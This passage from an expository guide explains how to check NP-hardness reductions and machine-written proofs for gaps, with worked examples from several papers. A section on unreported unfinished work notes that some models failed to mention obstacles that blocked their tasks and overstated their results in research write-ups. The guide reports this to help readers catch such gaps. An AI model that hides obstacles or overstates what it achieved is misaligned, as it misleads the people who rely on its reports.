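Gao also warns about how to store the equations. The next stage records each equation as an array of coefficients, with one entry for every ordered pair of coordinates, so the product $z_1z_2$ can go at position (1,2) or (2,1). Filling both positions makes the two entries cancel and the product disappear, because the original construction works modulo 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. People used to real numbers might fill both because they like to make such arrays symmetric.

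Each equation $x^2 - z_0x = 0$ becomes $x^2 = 0$, which forces every variable to be 0. In the clause equations, the only remaining term that matters is $z_0^2$, which occurs when the first two literals of a clause are both unnegated. If some clause starts that way, $z_0$ must also be 0 and the answer is no. If no clause does, setting $z_0 = 1$ and the rest to 0 gives a solution and the answer is yes. Gao's running example is a satisfiable formula of three clauses, one of them $x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \neg x_5$. The symmetric version of its system has no nonzero solution, but moving $\neg x_5$ to the front of the clause changes the answer to yes.

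### "Clearly polynomial"

An author who calls a reduction "clearly polynomial" is making a claim about the length of the output and about every step that produces it. DiCicco and colleagues present a reduction from Hamiltonian Path, the problem of finding a route that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. The target problem is to find a tree that connects all the vertices and has at most $k$ edges at each. For $k > 2$, the reduction attaches $k - 2$ new vertices to every old one, each by a single edge. These edges use up all but two of the $k$ edges allowed at each old vertex, so the rest of the tree must be a path.

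If $k$ is a constant such as 5, the map adds three vertices for each old one. If $k$ were part of the input and written in binary, $k = 2^{50}$ would take only 51 digits, but the map would have to add more than $10^{15}$ vertices for each old one. The proof is sound because a Hamiltonian Path instance contains no $k$, so $k$ is fixed in advance, but the printed proof omits this explanation.

A construction may use exponentially large numbers if the target problem takes its numbers in binary. Subset Sum asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given total. The standard reduction from 3SAT uses one decimal digit per variable and one per clause, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses produces numbers of up to 500 digits. In unary, where the number 7 takes seven marks, a 500-digit number would take at least 10^499 marks, far too many to write down. A different reduction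 is unlikely to help, because with unary numbers a table of reachable totals solves Subset Sum in polynomial time. The same problem arises whenever a construction turns a number into that many objects, such as a path of that length.

Two of the 2026 lattice papers use a large modulus, but only one needs the modulus's value to be polynomial in the input length. Hair and Sahai build tables with one column for every number modulo a prime. They pick the first prime between $S^Q$ and $2S^Q$, where $S$ is the sum of 100, the formula's length, its number of variables and its number of clauses, and $Q$ is a constant of at least 11. This prime exceeds $10^{22}$ even for the shortest formulas, but its value is polynomial in the input length, so a polynomial-time algorithm can create all the columns and find the prime by testing integers in order.

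Martin's modulus is the product of all primes below $4n^2$, where $n$ is the dimension. It exceeds $e^{3n^2}$ for $n \ge 4$, so it has more than 130 digits in dimension 10. No table could have as many columns as this modulus, but Martin's algorithm only calculates with the number, whose length grows roughly as $n^2$. The algorithm searches for a suitable matrix entry in steps of this modulus, so the entry it finds may be exponentially large even though the number of steps stays below a polynomial bound. Only the bound on steps matters for the running time, so a reader should check whether a proof establishes that bound or only the size of the entry.

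Precision needs the same care. Martin's reduction approximates an arbitrary lattice by one with extra algebraic structure, an ideal lattice, in order to carry known hardness results over. The approximation distorts relative lengths by a factor of at most $\kappa$, which is slightly more than 1. One of the known results says that it is NP-hard to find a nonzero lattice vector at most $\sqrt2$ times as long as the shortest, and a distortion could spoil the factor $\sqrt2$. In a lattice of integer points, however, squared lengths are whole numbers, so a small enough distortion changes nothing. It suffices that

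$$\kappa^2 < 1 + \frac{1}{2\lambda^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of the shortest nonzero vector.

If $\lambda = 2^{100}$, then $\kappa$ must lie within about $2^{-202}$ of 1. The algorithm scales its matrix up by a factor that grows with $(\sqrt\kappa + 1)/(\sqrt\kappa - 1)$, which is about $2^{204}$. This is harmless because it adds only a little over 200 binary digits to each entry, whereas an algorithm that took $2^{204}$ steps would be useless. Martin's hardness proof ends by checking that the required $\kappa$ is "not so small that it destroys running time". For the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a target, the known hardness factor is larger than needed, so $\kappa = 2$ is good enough.

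A single line of a construction can also require solving a hard problem. Martin's algorithm needs a lattice point near a given vector, but Martin stresses that it need not be the nearest, since finding the nearest would mean solving a closest vector problem inside the reduction. A simpler, randomised version of the algorithm repeats a loop until a certain ring has a desirable property. The test for that property takes one line of pseudocode, but it is as hard as finding the largest square that divides an integer, which has no known polynomial-time method on an ordinary computer. Martin therefore claims polynomial time for that version only on a quantum computer, and only if a conjecture holds. The deterministic version tests a different condition.

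A reduction's polynomial running time can also depend on a parameter staying fixed. The theorem that Gao explains has a parameter $\varepsilon$, and smaller values give a stronger hardness result. In Gao's version of the construction, the length of the constructed code grows roughly as $n^{27}$ for $\varepsilon = 1/2$, $n^{92}$ for $1/4$ and $n^{464}$ for $1/10$. These are all polynomial, but if $\varepsilon$ shrank as the input grew, the exponent would grow too, and Gao points out that the polynomial bound would no longer follow.

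DiCicco and colleagues omitted running time from their collection because they considered it easy but tedious to prove in every case. They explain that running time must be bounded because a map with exponential time could solve the source instance by brute force, making the reduction vacuous. Their prompts had no place for a running-time argument, and the two o1 answers they print don't include one. A model trained on such texts, as LlamaReduce was, could learn to end a reduction proof with the converse, though the experiment did not test for this. Omitting the running-time argument does little harm when the output is a graph with three vertices per clause, but it is dangerous when the construction involves large numbers.

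### Boundary instances

The designer of a reduction usually has a typical instance in mind, such as a formula with several clauses and three different variables in each, but the map must work on every instance. Before building anything, Hair and Sahai delete any clause that contains both a variable and its negation, any repeated literal within a clause, and any variable that occurs in no clause. They then assume that the formula has at least one variable, at least one clause and no empty clause. AI found a more complicated version of their proof in a few hours, and they then checked and refined it.

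The clean-up ensures that every remaining variable occurs in a clause. The proof needs this near the end of the converse, where it combines partial assignments from each clause into an assignment that must give every variable a value. If every clause contains a variable and its negation, the clean-up deletes every clause, and the resulting formula is satisfiable. A formula with an empty clause is unsatisfiable, since no literal can make that clause true. A complete map needs an output for both cases, and can use any fixed yes-instance for the first and any fixed no-instance for the second.

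Small values also cause problems inside the argument. Hair and Sahai use a polynomial of degree at most $n - 2$, where $n$ is the number of variables. For $n = 1$ that bound is negative, and they note that the polynomial is then zero.

Repeated literals can break an otherwise correct reduction. One variant of 3SAT requires every clause to have at least one true and one false literal. A common reduction from this variant to Max Cut, which asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with many edges between them, joins the three literals of each clause in a triangle. If the literals are not all equal, exactly two of the triangle's edges run between the groups, so the threshold is set at two edges per clause. But unless the graph allows double edges, the clause $(x, x, y)$ gives only the edge between $x$ and $y$. It then adds at most one edge to the cut, and the graph may have no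 cut that meets the threshold even when the answer to the original instance is yes. Gao's equations allow repeated literals because the product $(1-\ell_1)(1-\ell_2)(1-\ell_3)$ is zero exactly when some literal is true, even if two of the literals coincide.

Gao's estimates hold only when the number of variables exceeds some constant. Otherwise, the algorithm tries every assignment and outputs a fixed instance with the right answer. Brute force is legitimate here because the constant doesn't depend on the input.

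A less obvious gap concerns unsatisfiable formulas. Gao's construction produces a system of linear equations and uses any solution to define the target of the closest codeword problem. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the system may have no solution, and the reduction would then have no output. Gaussian elimination detects this case. By the forward direction of the proof, every satisfiable formula gives a solvable system, so when there is no solution the algorithm can safely output a known no-instance of the same length.

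### Writing out the case table

A reader can look for missing cases by drawing a table with a row for each type of gadget in the constructed instance and a column for each kind of witness. Each cell should contain the sentence of the proof that covers that combination rather than a tick, because a reader who is generally confident in the argument can easily tick a cell without checking it.

Vertex Cover asks for at most $k$ vertices that touch every edge, and Dominating Set asks for at most $k$ vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. One reduction from Vertex Cover to Dominating Set keeps the source graph and the threshold $k$, and adds, for each edge $uv$, a new vertex $w_{uv}$ joined to $u$ and $v$.

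| Vertex in the constructed graph | Forward: a vertex cover $S$ | Converse: a dominating set $D$ of old vertices only | Converse: a dominating set $D$ that includes new vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vertex $w_{uv}$ | $S$ contains $u$ or $v$ | $D$ contains $u$ or $v$, so it touches the edge $uv$ | If $D$ contains $w_{uv}$, replace it with $u$, which dominates everything $w_{uv}$ did |
| Old vertex with at least one edge | $S$ contains the vertex or its neighbour | Nothing to prove | Still dominated after the replacement |
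| Old vertex with no edges | | Nothing to prove | The replacement does not affect it |

The empty cell contains a real error, because the construction can fail when the source graph has a vertex with no edges. Such a vertex has no neighbour to dominate it, so a dominating set must include it, but a vertex cover need not. Let the source graph be the edge $ab$ with a separate vertex $c$, and let $k = 1$. The set $\{a\}$ is a vertex cover, so the answer is yes. The constructed graph is a triangle and the isolated vertex $c$, and any dominating set needs two vertices. The map therefore turns a yes-instance into a no-instance. This failure is in the forward direction, which readers tend to check less closely. Deleting vertices without edges at the start repairs the map. A designer who considers only connected graphs with at least one edge would not notice the problem.

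The table's columns must cover every object that meets the definition, which is easiest to ensure by deriving them from yes-or-no questions. Hair and Sahai do this when they show that an unsatisfiable formula gives a lattice with no short nonzero vector. They first ask whether every entry of the vector is a multiple of their prime. If not, they ask whether the number of entries that aren't multiples exceeds a certain threshold. The answers give three cases, and they prove a lower bound on the vector's length in each. The first case is easy to miss because such a vector is zero modulo the prime, so it can be mistaken for the zero vector, which the problem excludes.

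The rows must cover every part of the construction, including parts that the argument temporarily sets aside. Hair and Sahai discard table rows with too many nonzero entries while they reconstruct an assignment. Their conclusion concerns every row with a nonzero entry, so they finish by showing that it also holds for the discarded rows. For Gao's equations, the columns would be solutions with $z_0 \ne 0$ and solutions with $z_0 = 0$, and the rows would be the original and the auxiliary variables. Without the seemingly redundant equation, the cell for auxiliary variables and $z_0 = 0$ would be empty.

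## Proofs that stop short of the theorem they announce

A hardness proof can have a correct map, prove both directions of the equivalence and cover every case, yet still prove less than the stated theorem. The source problem may not be hard, or the map may run the wrong way. The constructed instances may fall outside the class named in the theorem. The argument may also depend on random choices or on a conjecture that the conclusion omits. Because every line of such a proof can be true, the reader has to compare what the argument proves with the theorem as stated.

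### A chain with an unproved link

Authors often prove NP-hardness through a chain of intermediate problems. Each step needs a proof or a citation, and it must end with exactly the problem that the next step starts from. Two steps can use the same name for problems that are defined differently.

Suppose a construction needs formulas in which no variable occurs often. The proof uses the fact that 3SAT stays NP-hard when each variable occurs at most three times, and then assumes that every clause contains three different variables, because the clause gadget is a triangle. The problem is NP-hard under the first restriction if clauses may also have only two literals, but with both restrictions every formula is satisfiable, so the reduction doesn't establish NP-hardness. Any $t$ clauses contain $3t$ places for variables, and each variable fills at most three of them, so at least $t$ different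 variables occur in those clauses. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can therefore assign each clause a different one of its variables. Setting each assigned variable to make its clause true satisfies the formula.

The chain therefore starts from a problem whose answer is always yes, and a flawless reduction from it proves nothing about the target. The hard version needs its own link from ordinary 3SAT. If a variable $x$ occurs $k \ge 2$ times, replace the occurrences with copies $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and add the clauses

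$$(\neg x_1 \lor x_2),\ (\neg x_2 \lor x_3),\ \dots,\ (\neg x_k \lor x_1).$$

If a copy is true, these clauses make the next one in the circle true, so all the copies agree. Each copy occurs three times, once in an original clause and twice in the circle. The new clauses have two literals, and no padding can bring them up to three different variables while keeping each variable to three occurrences, because that would make unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. A reader who writes out the full definition at each stage of the chain will see the mismatch, but will probably miss it if they write only "3SAT variant".

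### An upper bound presented as a lower bound

Reducing the new problem to a known hard one, the mistake described in the first section, is easy to miss in a finished proof because the central claim is an "if and only if" statement, which has the same form whichever problem is reduced to the other.

It is easy to decide whether $k$ of a given list of meetings, each with a start and an end time, can share one room. Repeatedly choosing the meeting that ends earliest among those still compatible gives the largest possible set. Now consider a graph with a vertex for each meeting and an edge between any two that overlap. It has an independent set of size $k$ if and only if $k$ meetings fit in the room. The graph can be built in polynomial time, both directions of the equivalence hold, and Independent Set is NP-hard. An author could write "hence room scheduling is NP-hard" after these steps, but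 that does not follow from them.

The map starts from an arbitrary list of meetings, so it shows only that room scheduling is no harder than Independent Set. A hardness proof would have to turn an arbitrary graph into meetings, which this construction cannot do. For example, no four meetings can overlap in the pattern of a square, where each meeting overlaps its two neighbors but not the one opposite. If meetings 1 and 3 are disjoint, then 2 and 4, which each overlap 1 and 3, must both be under way between them, so 2 and 4 overlap each other. A reviewer can find the direction of a reduction by identifying the instance that the proof introduces as arbitrary and checking that it belongs to the source problem.

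### Hardness for the wrong class of inputs

Independent Set is NP-hard on graphs in general but easy on graphs that come from meetings. Hardness on one class of graphs carries over to any wider class that contains it, but not necessarily to a narrower class within it. A proof of hardness for a restricted class must therefore show that every constructed instance belongs to that class.

Suppose the theorem states that Independent Set is NP-hard on graphs where each vertex has at most three neighbours. In the reduction from 3SAT, a vertex has two neighbours in its triangle and one more for every occurrence of the opposite literal. The unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses on three variables contains each literal four times, so every vertex of its graph has six neighbours. The reduction is correct, but it doesn't prove the theorem. To fix this, the proof can use the circle of copies to limit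 how often each literal occurs, and represent each two-literal clause by a single edge instead of a triangle. Then no vertex has more than three neighbours.

Proofs about approximation can have the same kind of gap. Any assignment satisfies seven of those eight clauses, so the graph for this unsatisfiable formula has an independent set of size 7, compared with 8 for a satisfiable formula of the same length. The reduction shows that finding the exact maximum is hard. It would show that finding even half the maximum is hard only if the graphs of unsatisfiable formulas had no independent set more than slightly larger than half the threshold.

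### A conclusion with its assumption left out

Some reductions use random choices. Suppose the map always turns a no-instance into a no-instance, and turns a yes-instance into a yes-instance with probability at least one half. If the target problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, we could run the map 20 times on one source instance and answer yes if any of the results was a yes-instance. We would always be right on a no-instance, and would be wrong on a yes-instance with probability at most $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million.

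Problems that have an algorithm with this one-sided error form the class RP, for randomised polynomial time. If an NP-hard problem has a randomised reduction of this kind to the target, then a fast algorithm for the target would put all of NP inside RP. That would be almost as surprising as P = NP, but it is a weaker consequence, because P lies inside RP and nobody has proved that the two are equal.

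The shortest vector problem, which asks for the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, spent almost three decades in this position. Hair and Sahai recount its history. In 1981 Peter van Emde Boas proved the exact problem NP-hard when the length of a vector means its largest coordinate in absolute value, and asked whether the same holds for ordinary Euclidean length. In 1998 Miklós Ajtai used randomness to show that a polynomial-time algorithm for the Euclidean problem would imply that NP is contained in RP. Daniele Micciancio extended the hardness to approximation within some constant factor. By 2005 Subhash Khot had extended it to every constant factor, again showing that a polynomial-time algorithm would imply that NP is contained in RP.

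The randomness came from one component, a lattice with many points near some target but no short nonzero vector. Researchers needed it to carry over their deterministic reductions for the closest vector problem, but they could build it only at random. Until deterministic reductions appeared in 2026, anyone who wrote "the Euclidean shortest vector problem is NP-hard" without qualification was overstating the result, even if they then gave Ajtai's argument correctly. That argument showed only that the problem is hard unless NP is contained in RP.

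Stronger results needed stronger assumptions. Khot, and later Ishay Haviv and Oded Regev, proved hardness for factors that grow with the dimension, assuming that some NP problems have no randomised algorithm running in quasipolynomial time ($2^{(\log n)^c}$ steps for some constant $c$). For lengths measured by the largest coordinate, Priyanka Mukhopadhyay proved hardness for a polynomial factor in 2022, assuming the Projection Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to satisfy even a small fraction of certain constraints. The table shows the conclusion that each kind of argument supports.

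| What the reduction uses | What a polynomial-time algorithm for the target would imply |
|---|---|
| A deterministic polynomial-time map | P = NP |
| Random choices with one-sided error, in polynomial time | NP is contained in RP |
| Random choices, in quasipolynomial time | Every problem in NP has a randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithm |
| A deterministic polynomial-time map that works only if a conjecture holds | P = NP, or the conjecture is false |

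In a long proof, the random step may be a single phrase, such as "choose a vector uniformly" or "for most choices of the matrix". The reader should search for such phrases, and for the words "assuming" and "conjecture", then check that the theorem states any condition they introduce.

### How often model proofs are incomplete

The published counts of failures in model-written proofs come from other parts of mathematics. The nearest to reductions is a study of graph theory. Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, gave five models 63 problems, of which 11 asked for proofs at graduate level. Three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics marked those proofs against reference solutions, without knowing which model had written which. They gave any proof short of full marks one of four labels:

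- a hallucinated definition, where the model invents or misstates a theorem;
- the right method with an error in carrying it out;
- the wrong method;
- incomplete reasoning, where a correct argument stops before its conclusion.

These models submitted something even when they could not finish a proof, so the automated grader never used its fifth label, for refusing to answer.

Human graders found that GPT-5 proved 81 percent of the 11 statements when simply asked, while the other four models proved between 0 and 21 percent. All five are well behind current models, so the kinds of failure are of more lasting interest than the rates. The most common failure was making errors in carrying out the right method. On one task, which every model failed at least some of the time, the main failure was incomplete reasoning. The task concerns odd cycles in 3-connected graphs, which stay connected after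 any two vertices are removed, and a full answer must produce four such cycles. Nader and colleagues report that the models understood in principle how to use the Fan Lemma, the main tool, but did not complete the construction.

The task shows how much of a proof can remain after the main idea. Let $C$ be an odd cycle and $v$ a vertex outside it. The Fan Lemma gives three paths from $v$ to $C$ that share only $v$ and meet $C$ only at their ends. A model that stops here has used the right theorem and written nothing false, but it has not shown that there is any odd cycle other than $C$.

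Finally, any two of the paths form a cycle with either arc of $C$ between their ends. The lengths of the two arcs add up to an odd number, so exactly one of the two cycles is odd. The three pairs of paths give three odd cycles, and $C$ is the fourth.

There is also the case where $C$ passes through every vertex, so there is no $v$. Then $C$ has at least five vertices. Every vertex of a 3-connected graph has at least three neighbours, so each vertex has at least one edge outside $C$, and there are at least three such edges in total. Each splits $C$ into two cycles, exactly one of which is odd, which again gives four in total.

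The label for incomplete reasoning probably undercounts omissions, because each answer gets only one label and the definition covers arguments that stop early. A proof that skipped the case without $v$ but ended with "as required" might well count as an error in execution. The human graders used the label on eight of the 11 topics, while GPT-4o, marking the same answers, used it on four. The humans also disagreed about whether answers were correct. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 depending on the pair of graders and the prompt.

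Other classifications sort omissions differently. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 proof problems and sorted the failures into ten types. Besides "Incomplete Proof", these include "Wrong Division" (a faulty split into cases) and "Boundary Neglect". Some of the models solved less than a fifth of the problems, and prompting them to reflect on particular kinds of failure was not enough to fix the faults. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) lists missing edge cases and skipped computations as errors of logic, but puts reasoning about a narrower problem under hallucination. A hardness proof for the wrong class of inputs would be hard to place in that scheme, because its reasoning can be sound and its problem close to the right one.

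*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) grades errors by their consequences. An error is fatal if it breaks the argument or prevents it from establishing the conclusion, and one listed example is proving only one direction of an equivalence. A reduction without its converse therefore fails, however good the rest is. Annotators record each error by the number of the step where it occurs. A missing converse has no step of its own, so they have to assign it to an existing step, such as the one that draws the conclusion.

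Omissions are easier to count when the proof is in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. A model writing in Lean must either justify a step or leave a visible gap, such as an open goal or the placeholder `sorry`. In *MA-ProofBench* (2026), which tests theorem proving in mathematical analysis, the two main sources of error were incomplete proofs and references to library theorems that do not exist or do not fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 80 proofs unfinished on the harder of the two levels, far more than the other models. These figures do not carry over to proofs in prose, where a model can write "the remaining case is similar" without a program flagging the missing step.

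### Signs of a proof that is only asserted

A program can catch some of these texts without understanding the mathematics. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that develops a proof over several rounds, and names its main target as "failing by *omission*". The system normally repairs a gap by replacing one marked passage. If that fails twice, a model may rewrite the whole document, and could then return a summary instead of the proof.

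The system therefore compares the rewrite with the previous version. It rejects a rewrite that is empty or shorter than 0.6 times the old length. It also rejects one shorter than 1.2 times the old length if the text contains at least three phrases that review or assert a proof, such as "all gaps are now closed". For a proof of 10,000 characters, anything under 6,000 fails, and anything under 12,000 fails if it has three such phrases. The rule discards a correct proof that is half as long as the old one and accepts a long wrong one, so it suits a system that can keep the old version without losing anything. For a human reader, a short text full of assurances is a reason to look for a missing argument, but it doesn't prove that one is missing.

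In a second, structural check, the program extracts the theorem and lemmas from the document, records which proofs refer to which claims, and finds the claims that depend on no others. It then computes the fraction of these that have a finished proof. Suppose a hardness theorem rests on three lemmas, one for each direction of the reduction and one stating that the intermediate problem is NP-hard. If only the third lacks a proof, the fraction is two thirds. But if the author never stated the third lemma, the program finds two lemmas, both proved, and reports a perfect score, because it can count only stated claims.

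For unstated claims Zhao and colleagues rely on language models. One looks for gaps and another judges whether the whole text proves the target statement. A third asks whether the proof has read the problem as intended or has chosen a reading that makes it trivial. That last question is the one to put to a theorem about planar graphs whose proof never mentions planarity. (How far such judgements can be trusted, when a grader may reward the look of completeness, is a separate matter.)

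Replacing the prose with a fixed format allows stricter checks. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five models to prove that two short programs always behave alike. Each proof breaks the programs into fragments and makes a claim about each pair of fragments. A model may mark a claim as an assumption instead of proving it, and a solver then tests the assumption. Two of the conditions for accepting a proof correspond to the faults in this section. *Completeness* requires every premise the argument needs to be justified or listed as an assumption. *Connection to the goal* requires the final claim to concern the given programs and cover every permitted input.

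Across 1,000 attempts, 200 for each model, 87 first responses left a required premise unlinked and 46 proved something other than the goal. GPT-6-Luna produced 57 of the 87 responses with an unlinked premise, and GPT-6.1-Sol produced one. The solver confirmed every assumed claim in 542 first responses, but 32 of these still had a false connecting step, typically because the claim about one fragment did not supply what the claim about the next one required. The 3SAT chain fails in the same way when its first step produces two-literal clauses and its second step needs three-literal clauses.

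The models correctly judged the programs equivalent in 906 of 1,000 free-form answers, but only 564 of their first formal proofs passed. Every pair was equivalent, so a model inclined to answer "equivalent" would do well on the first count. Wang and colleagues then gave the models feedback from the checkers. Of the attempts that had first failed on a rejected step, 79 percent ended with an accepted proof, compared with 37 percent of those that had proved the wrong goal. The second group had only 46 cases, so its exact rate is uncertain, but the difference is large. Proofs of the wrong goal may be harder to repair because they may need a new argument rather than a correction to one step.

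A reader can also check these two conditions by hand, by writing down what each step of a hardness proof proves and what the next step needs. The last entry should have the same problem, class of inputs, approximation factor and assumptions as the theorem.

### Unfinished work that goes unreported

An incomplete proof does less harm if its author marks the gap. Evidence on whether models do this comes mostly from tasks other than proofs. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two of them more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests did not cover mathematics, so they don't measure how often models leave gaps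 in proofs unmentioned. They show that a newer model is not necessarily better at reporting what it could not do, and that explicit instructions can help.

Models have also overstated their results in research write-ups. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, but both models' write-ups overstated the results. This was only one task, and the evaluators could compare the claims with a numerical outcome. A hardness proof has no such number, so a reader can find an overstated conclusion only by checking it against the argument.

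By contrast, when the system built by Zhao and colleagues cannot prove the full claim, it records the strongest partial result it has proved completely and names the obligation that is still open. It cannot declare a problem solved while any gap it has marked as critical remains. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version in which the agents carry forward a summary of earlier rounds instead of itemised records of proofs, open gaps and past attempts. Mathematicians who did not know which version had produced which proof passed 16 of 30 proofs with summaries and 25 of 30 with the records. The difference is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$), but it fits the suspicion that a summary can omit an open obligation. Someone asking a model for a reduction can likewise ask it to mark each of the seven obligations as proved or open.

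## Reading a machine-written reduction line by line

Language models write fluent prose, which makes it easy to accept each step of a proof without checking it. Readers are less likely to do this if they have already written down what the proof must establish, so the order of reading matters. One workable order has six steps.

1. Fix the exact statement. Copy out the target problem, the permitted inputs and the conclusion, and expand every definition.
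2. Read the construction without its motivation. Skip the paragraphs that explain the idea, replace suggestive names with neutral ones, and build one small instance from the definitions.
3. List the seven obligations, and write beside each one where the text meets it.
4. For each line, name what it uses: a definition, an earlier line, a hypothesis or a citation. Open the citations.
5. Attack the converse with witnesses the designer did not intend.
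6. Compare the last line with the theorem.

Naming what each line uses takes the longest, but it also lets the reader find hypotheses that no line uses. Either the theorem doesn't need such a hypothesis, or the step that needed it is missing.

*Pseudo-Closed Family Verification is NP-Complete* is a good text to practise on. Sebastian Rudolph, a computer scientist at TU Dresden, worked out the hardness proof with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the argument is only about four pages long.

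### The statement

A closure operator on a finite set $S$ is a function $\varphi$ that maps each subset $A$ of $S$ to a subset $\varphi(A)$ that contains $A$. If $A \subseteq B$, then $\varphi(A) \subseteq \varphi(B)$. Applying $\varphi$ twice must also give the same result as applying it once. A subset $A$ is closed if $\varphi(A) = A$. For example, $S$ could be a list of properties, and $\varphi$ could add every property that the chosen ones imply.

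A set $P$ is pseudo-closed if it is not closed and it contains $\varphi(Q)$ for every pseudo-closed proper subset $Q$ of $P$. The definition is recursive, and because $Q$ is always smaller than $P$, one can apply it by starting with the smallest sets and working upwards. The rules "$P$ implies $\varphi(P)$", one for each pseudo-closed $P$, form the shortest list of implications that generates $\varphi$.

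Given a set $S$ and a family of subsets of $S$, the problem is to decide whether some closure operator has exactly that family as its pseudo-closed sets. Rudolph calls the family valid if such an operator exists. Bernhard Ganter raised the question at a conference in September 2025 and offered two necessary conditions. Another attendee soon produced a family that met both but was not valid.

Most of the proof rests on one fact, the "sandwich property". If $Q$ and $P$ are pseudo-closed and $Q$ is a proper subset of $P$, then

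$$Q \subsetneq \varphi(Q) \subsetneq P.$$

The set $\varphi(Q)$ is larger than $Q$ because $Q$ is not closed. It lies inside $P$ by definition, and it cannot equal $P$ because it is closed and $P$ is not.

Rudolph's first example illustrates this fact. Let $S = \{a,b,c,d\}$, and let the family be $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. Each single element has to close to a pair inside $\{a,b,c\}$. Suppose $\varphi(\{a\}) = \{a,b\}$. This closed set contains $b$, so $\varphi(\{b\})$ is also $\{a,b\}$. Any closed set containing $a$ or $b$ must then contain both, so neither $\{a,c\}$ nor $\{b,c\}$ can be closed. Since $c$ has no pair to close to, the family is not valid. With four single elements, the closures can be the pairs $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, and the family $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$, $\{d\}$, $\{a,b,c,d\}$ is valid as long as $S$ has a fifth element that can be added to the largest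 set when it is closed.

Before reading on, a checker can underline "exactly" and "some closure operator" in the statement. The first means that the operator may have no other pseudo-closed sets, and the second means that the proof of the converse must start from an arbitrary closure operator.

### The construction, without its names

The source problem is Monotone NAE-3SAT, where "NAE" stands for "not all equal". An instance has variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and clauses. Each clause is a set of three distinct variables, none negated. The question is whether some assignment gives every clause at least one true and one false variable.

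The map creates two elements $x_i$ and $y_i$ for each variable, and one extra element $z$. Let $T$ be the set of all the $x_i$ and $y_i$, and let $S = T \cup \{z\}$. For every variable, and for every clause $C_j = \{x_a, x_b, x_c\}$, define

$$V_i = T \setminus \{x_i, y_i\}, \qquad D_j^+ = T \setminus \{x_a, x_b, x_c\}, \qquad D_j^- = T \setminus \{y_a, y_b, y_c\}.$$

The family consists of these sets and $T$. With $k$ clauses, it has $n + 2k + 1$ sets over $2n + 1$ elements.

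Rudolph calls the sets $V_i$ "assignment indicators" and the others "all-true detectors" and "all-false detectors", and credits Claude with coining some of the proof's names. The names are helpful, but the converse still has to prove that the sets do what the names describe. At this stage $D_j^+$ is only $T$ with three elements removed. For a single clause on three variables, $D_1^+$ is $\{y_1, y_2, y_3\}$, $D_1^-$ is $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$, and $V_1$ is $\{x_2, x_3, y_2, y_3\}$.

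A reader can quickly learn what a part of a reduction is for by deleting it and seeing what fails. Without $z$, the set $T$ would be all of $S$. Since $S$ is closed under every closure operator, $T$ could never be pseudo-closed, and every formula would give a no-instance.

Suppose instead that we keep $z$ but leave $T$ out of the family. Let $\varphi$ add $z$ to every set that contains one of the $V_i$, $D_j^+$ or $D_j^-$, and leave all other sets unchanged. None of the $V_i$, $D_j^+$ and $D_j^-$ contains another, so each is pseudo-closed. Any other set that is not closed contains one of them and lacks $z$, so it is not pseudo-closed. The family is therefore valid for every formula.

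That includes unsatisfiable ones, such as the formula with five variables and all ten possible clauses, where three of any five truth values must agree. The full construction turns this formula into 26 sets. One of them, $T$, belongs to none of the three named kinds, so a careless copy could easily omit it.

### Where the text meets each obligation

| Obligation | Where the proof meets it | What remains for the reader |
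|---|---|---|
| Hard source | A citation of Thomas Schaefer's 1978 classification of satisfiability problems | Check that the cited version has three distinct variables in each clause |
| Direction of the map | It starts from an arbitrary formula | Nothing |
| Every instance | The construction assumes $n \ge 2$ | Deal with smaller $n$ |
| Time and size | The counts of sets and elements | Nothing |
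| Forward direction | Three lemmas and an induction | Follow the cases |
| Converse direction | A fact about $V_i$ and one lemma | Try odd operators |
| The theorem stated | A separate proof of membership in NP | Compare it with the announcement |

The 3SAT chain in the previous section broke over a detail like the distinct variables, but here the answer is reassuring. If the cited version allowed a clause $(x, x, y)$, that clause would require $x$ and $y$ to differ. Three new variables $p$, $q$ and $r$ can express the same condition in clauses of the required form:

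$$\{x,y,p\},\ \{x,y,q\},\ \{x,y,r\},\ \{p,q,r\}.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are equal, the first three clauses force $p$, $q$ and $r$ to take the opposite value, which violates the last clause. If $x$ and $y$ differ, the first three clauses hold automatically, and $p$, $q$ and $r$ are free to satisfy the last. A clause $(x,x,x)$ makes the formula unsatisfiable, so the map can output a fixed no-instance. A reviewer of Rudolph's paper offered another route by pointing out that László Lovász had already treated an equivalent colouring problem in 1973. In that problem, each clause becomes a set of three distinct points, and the task is to colour the points with two colours so that every set contains both.

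The condition $n \ge 2$ excludes formulas with one variable. These have no clauses, since a clause needs three variables, so the answer is yes and the reduction can map them to any fixed yes-instance. The reason for the condition appears only at the end of the proof, where an induction starts from the empty set and relies on the empty set not being in the family. When $n = 1$, the empty set is in the family because $V_1$ is empty.

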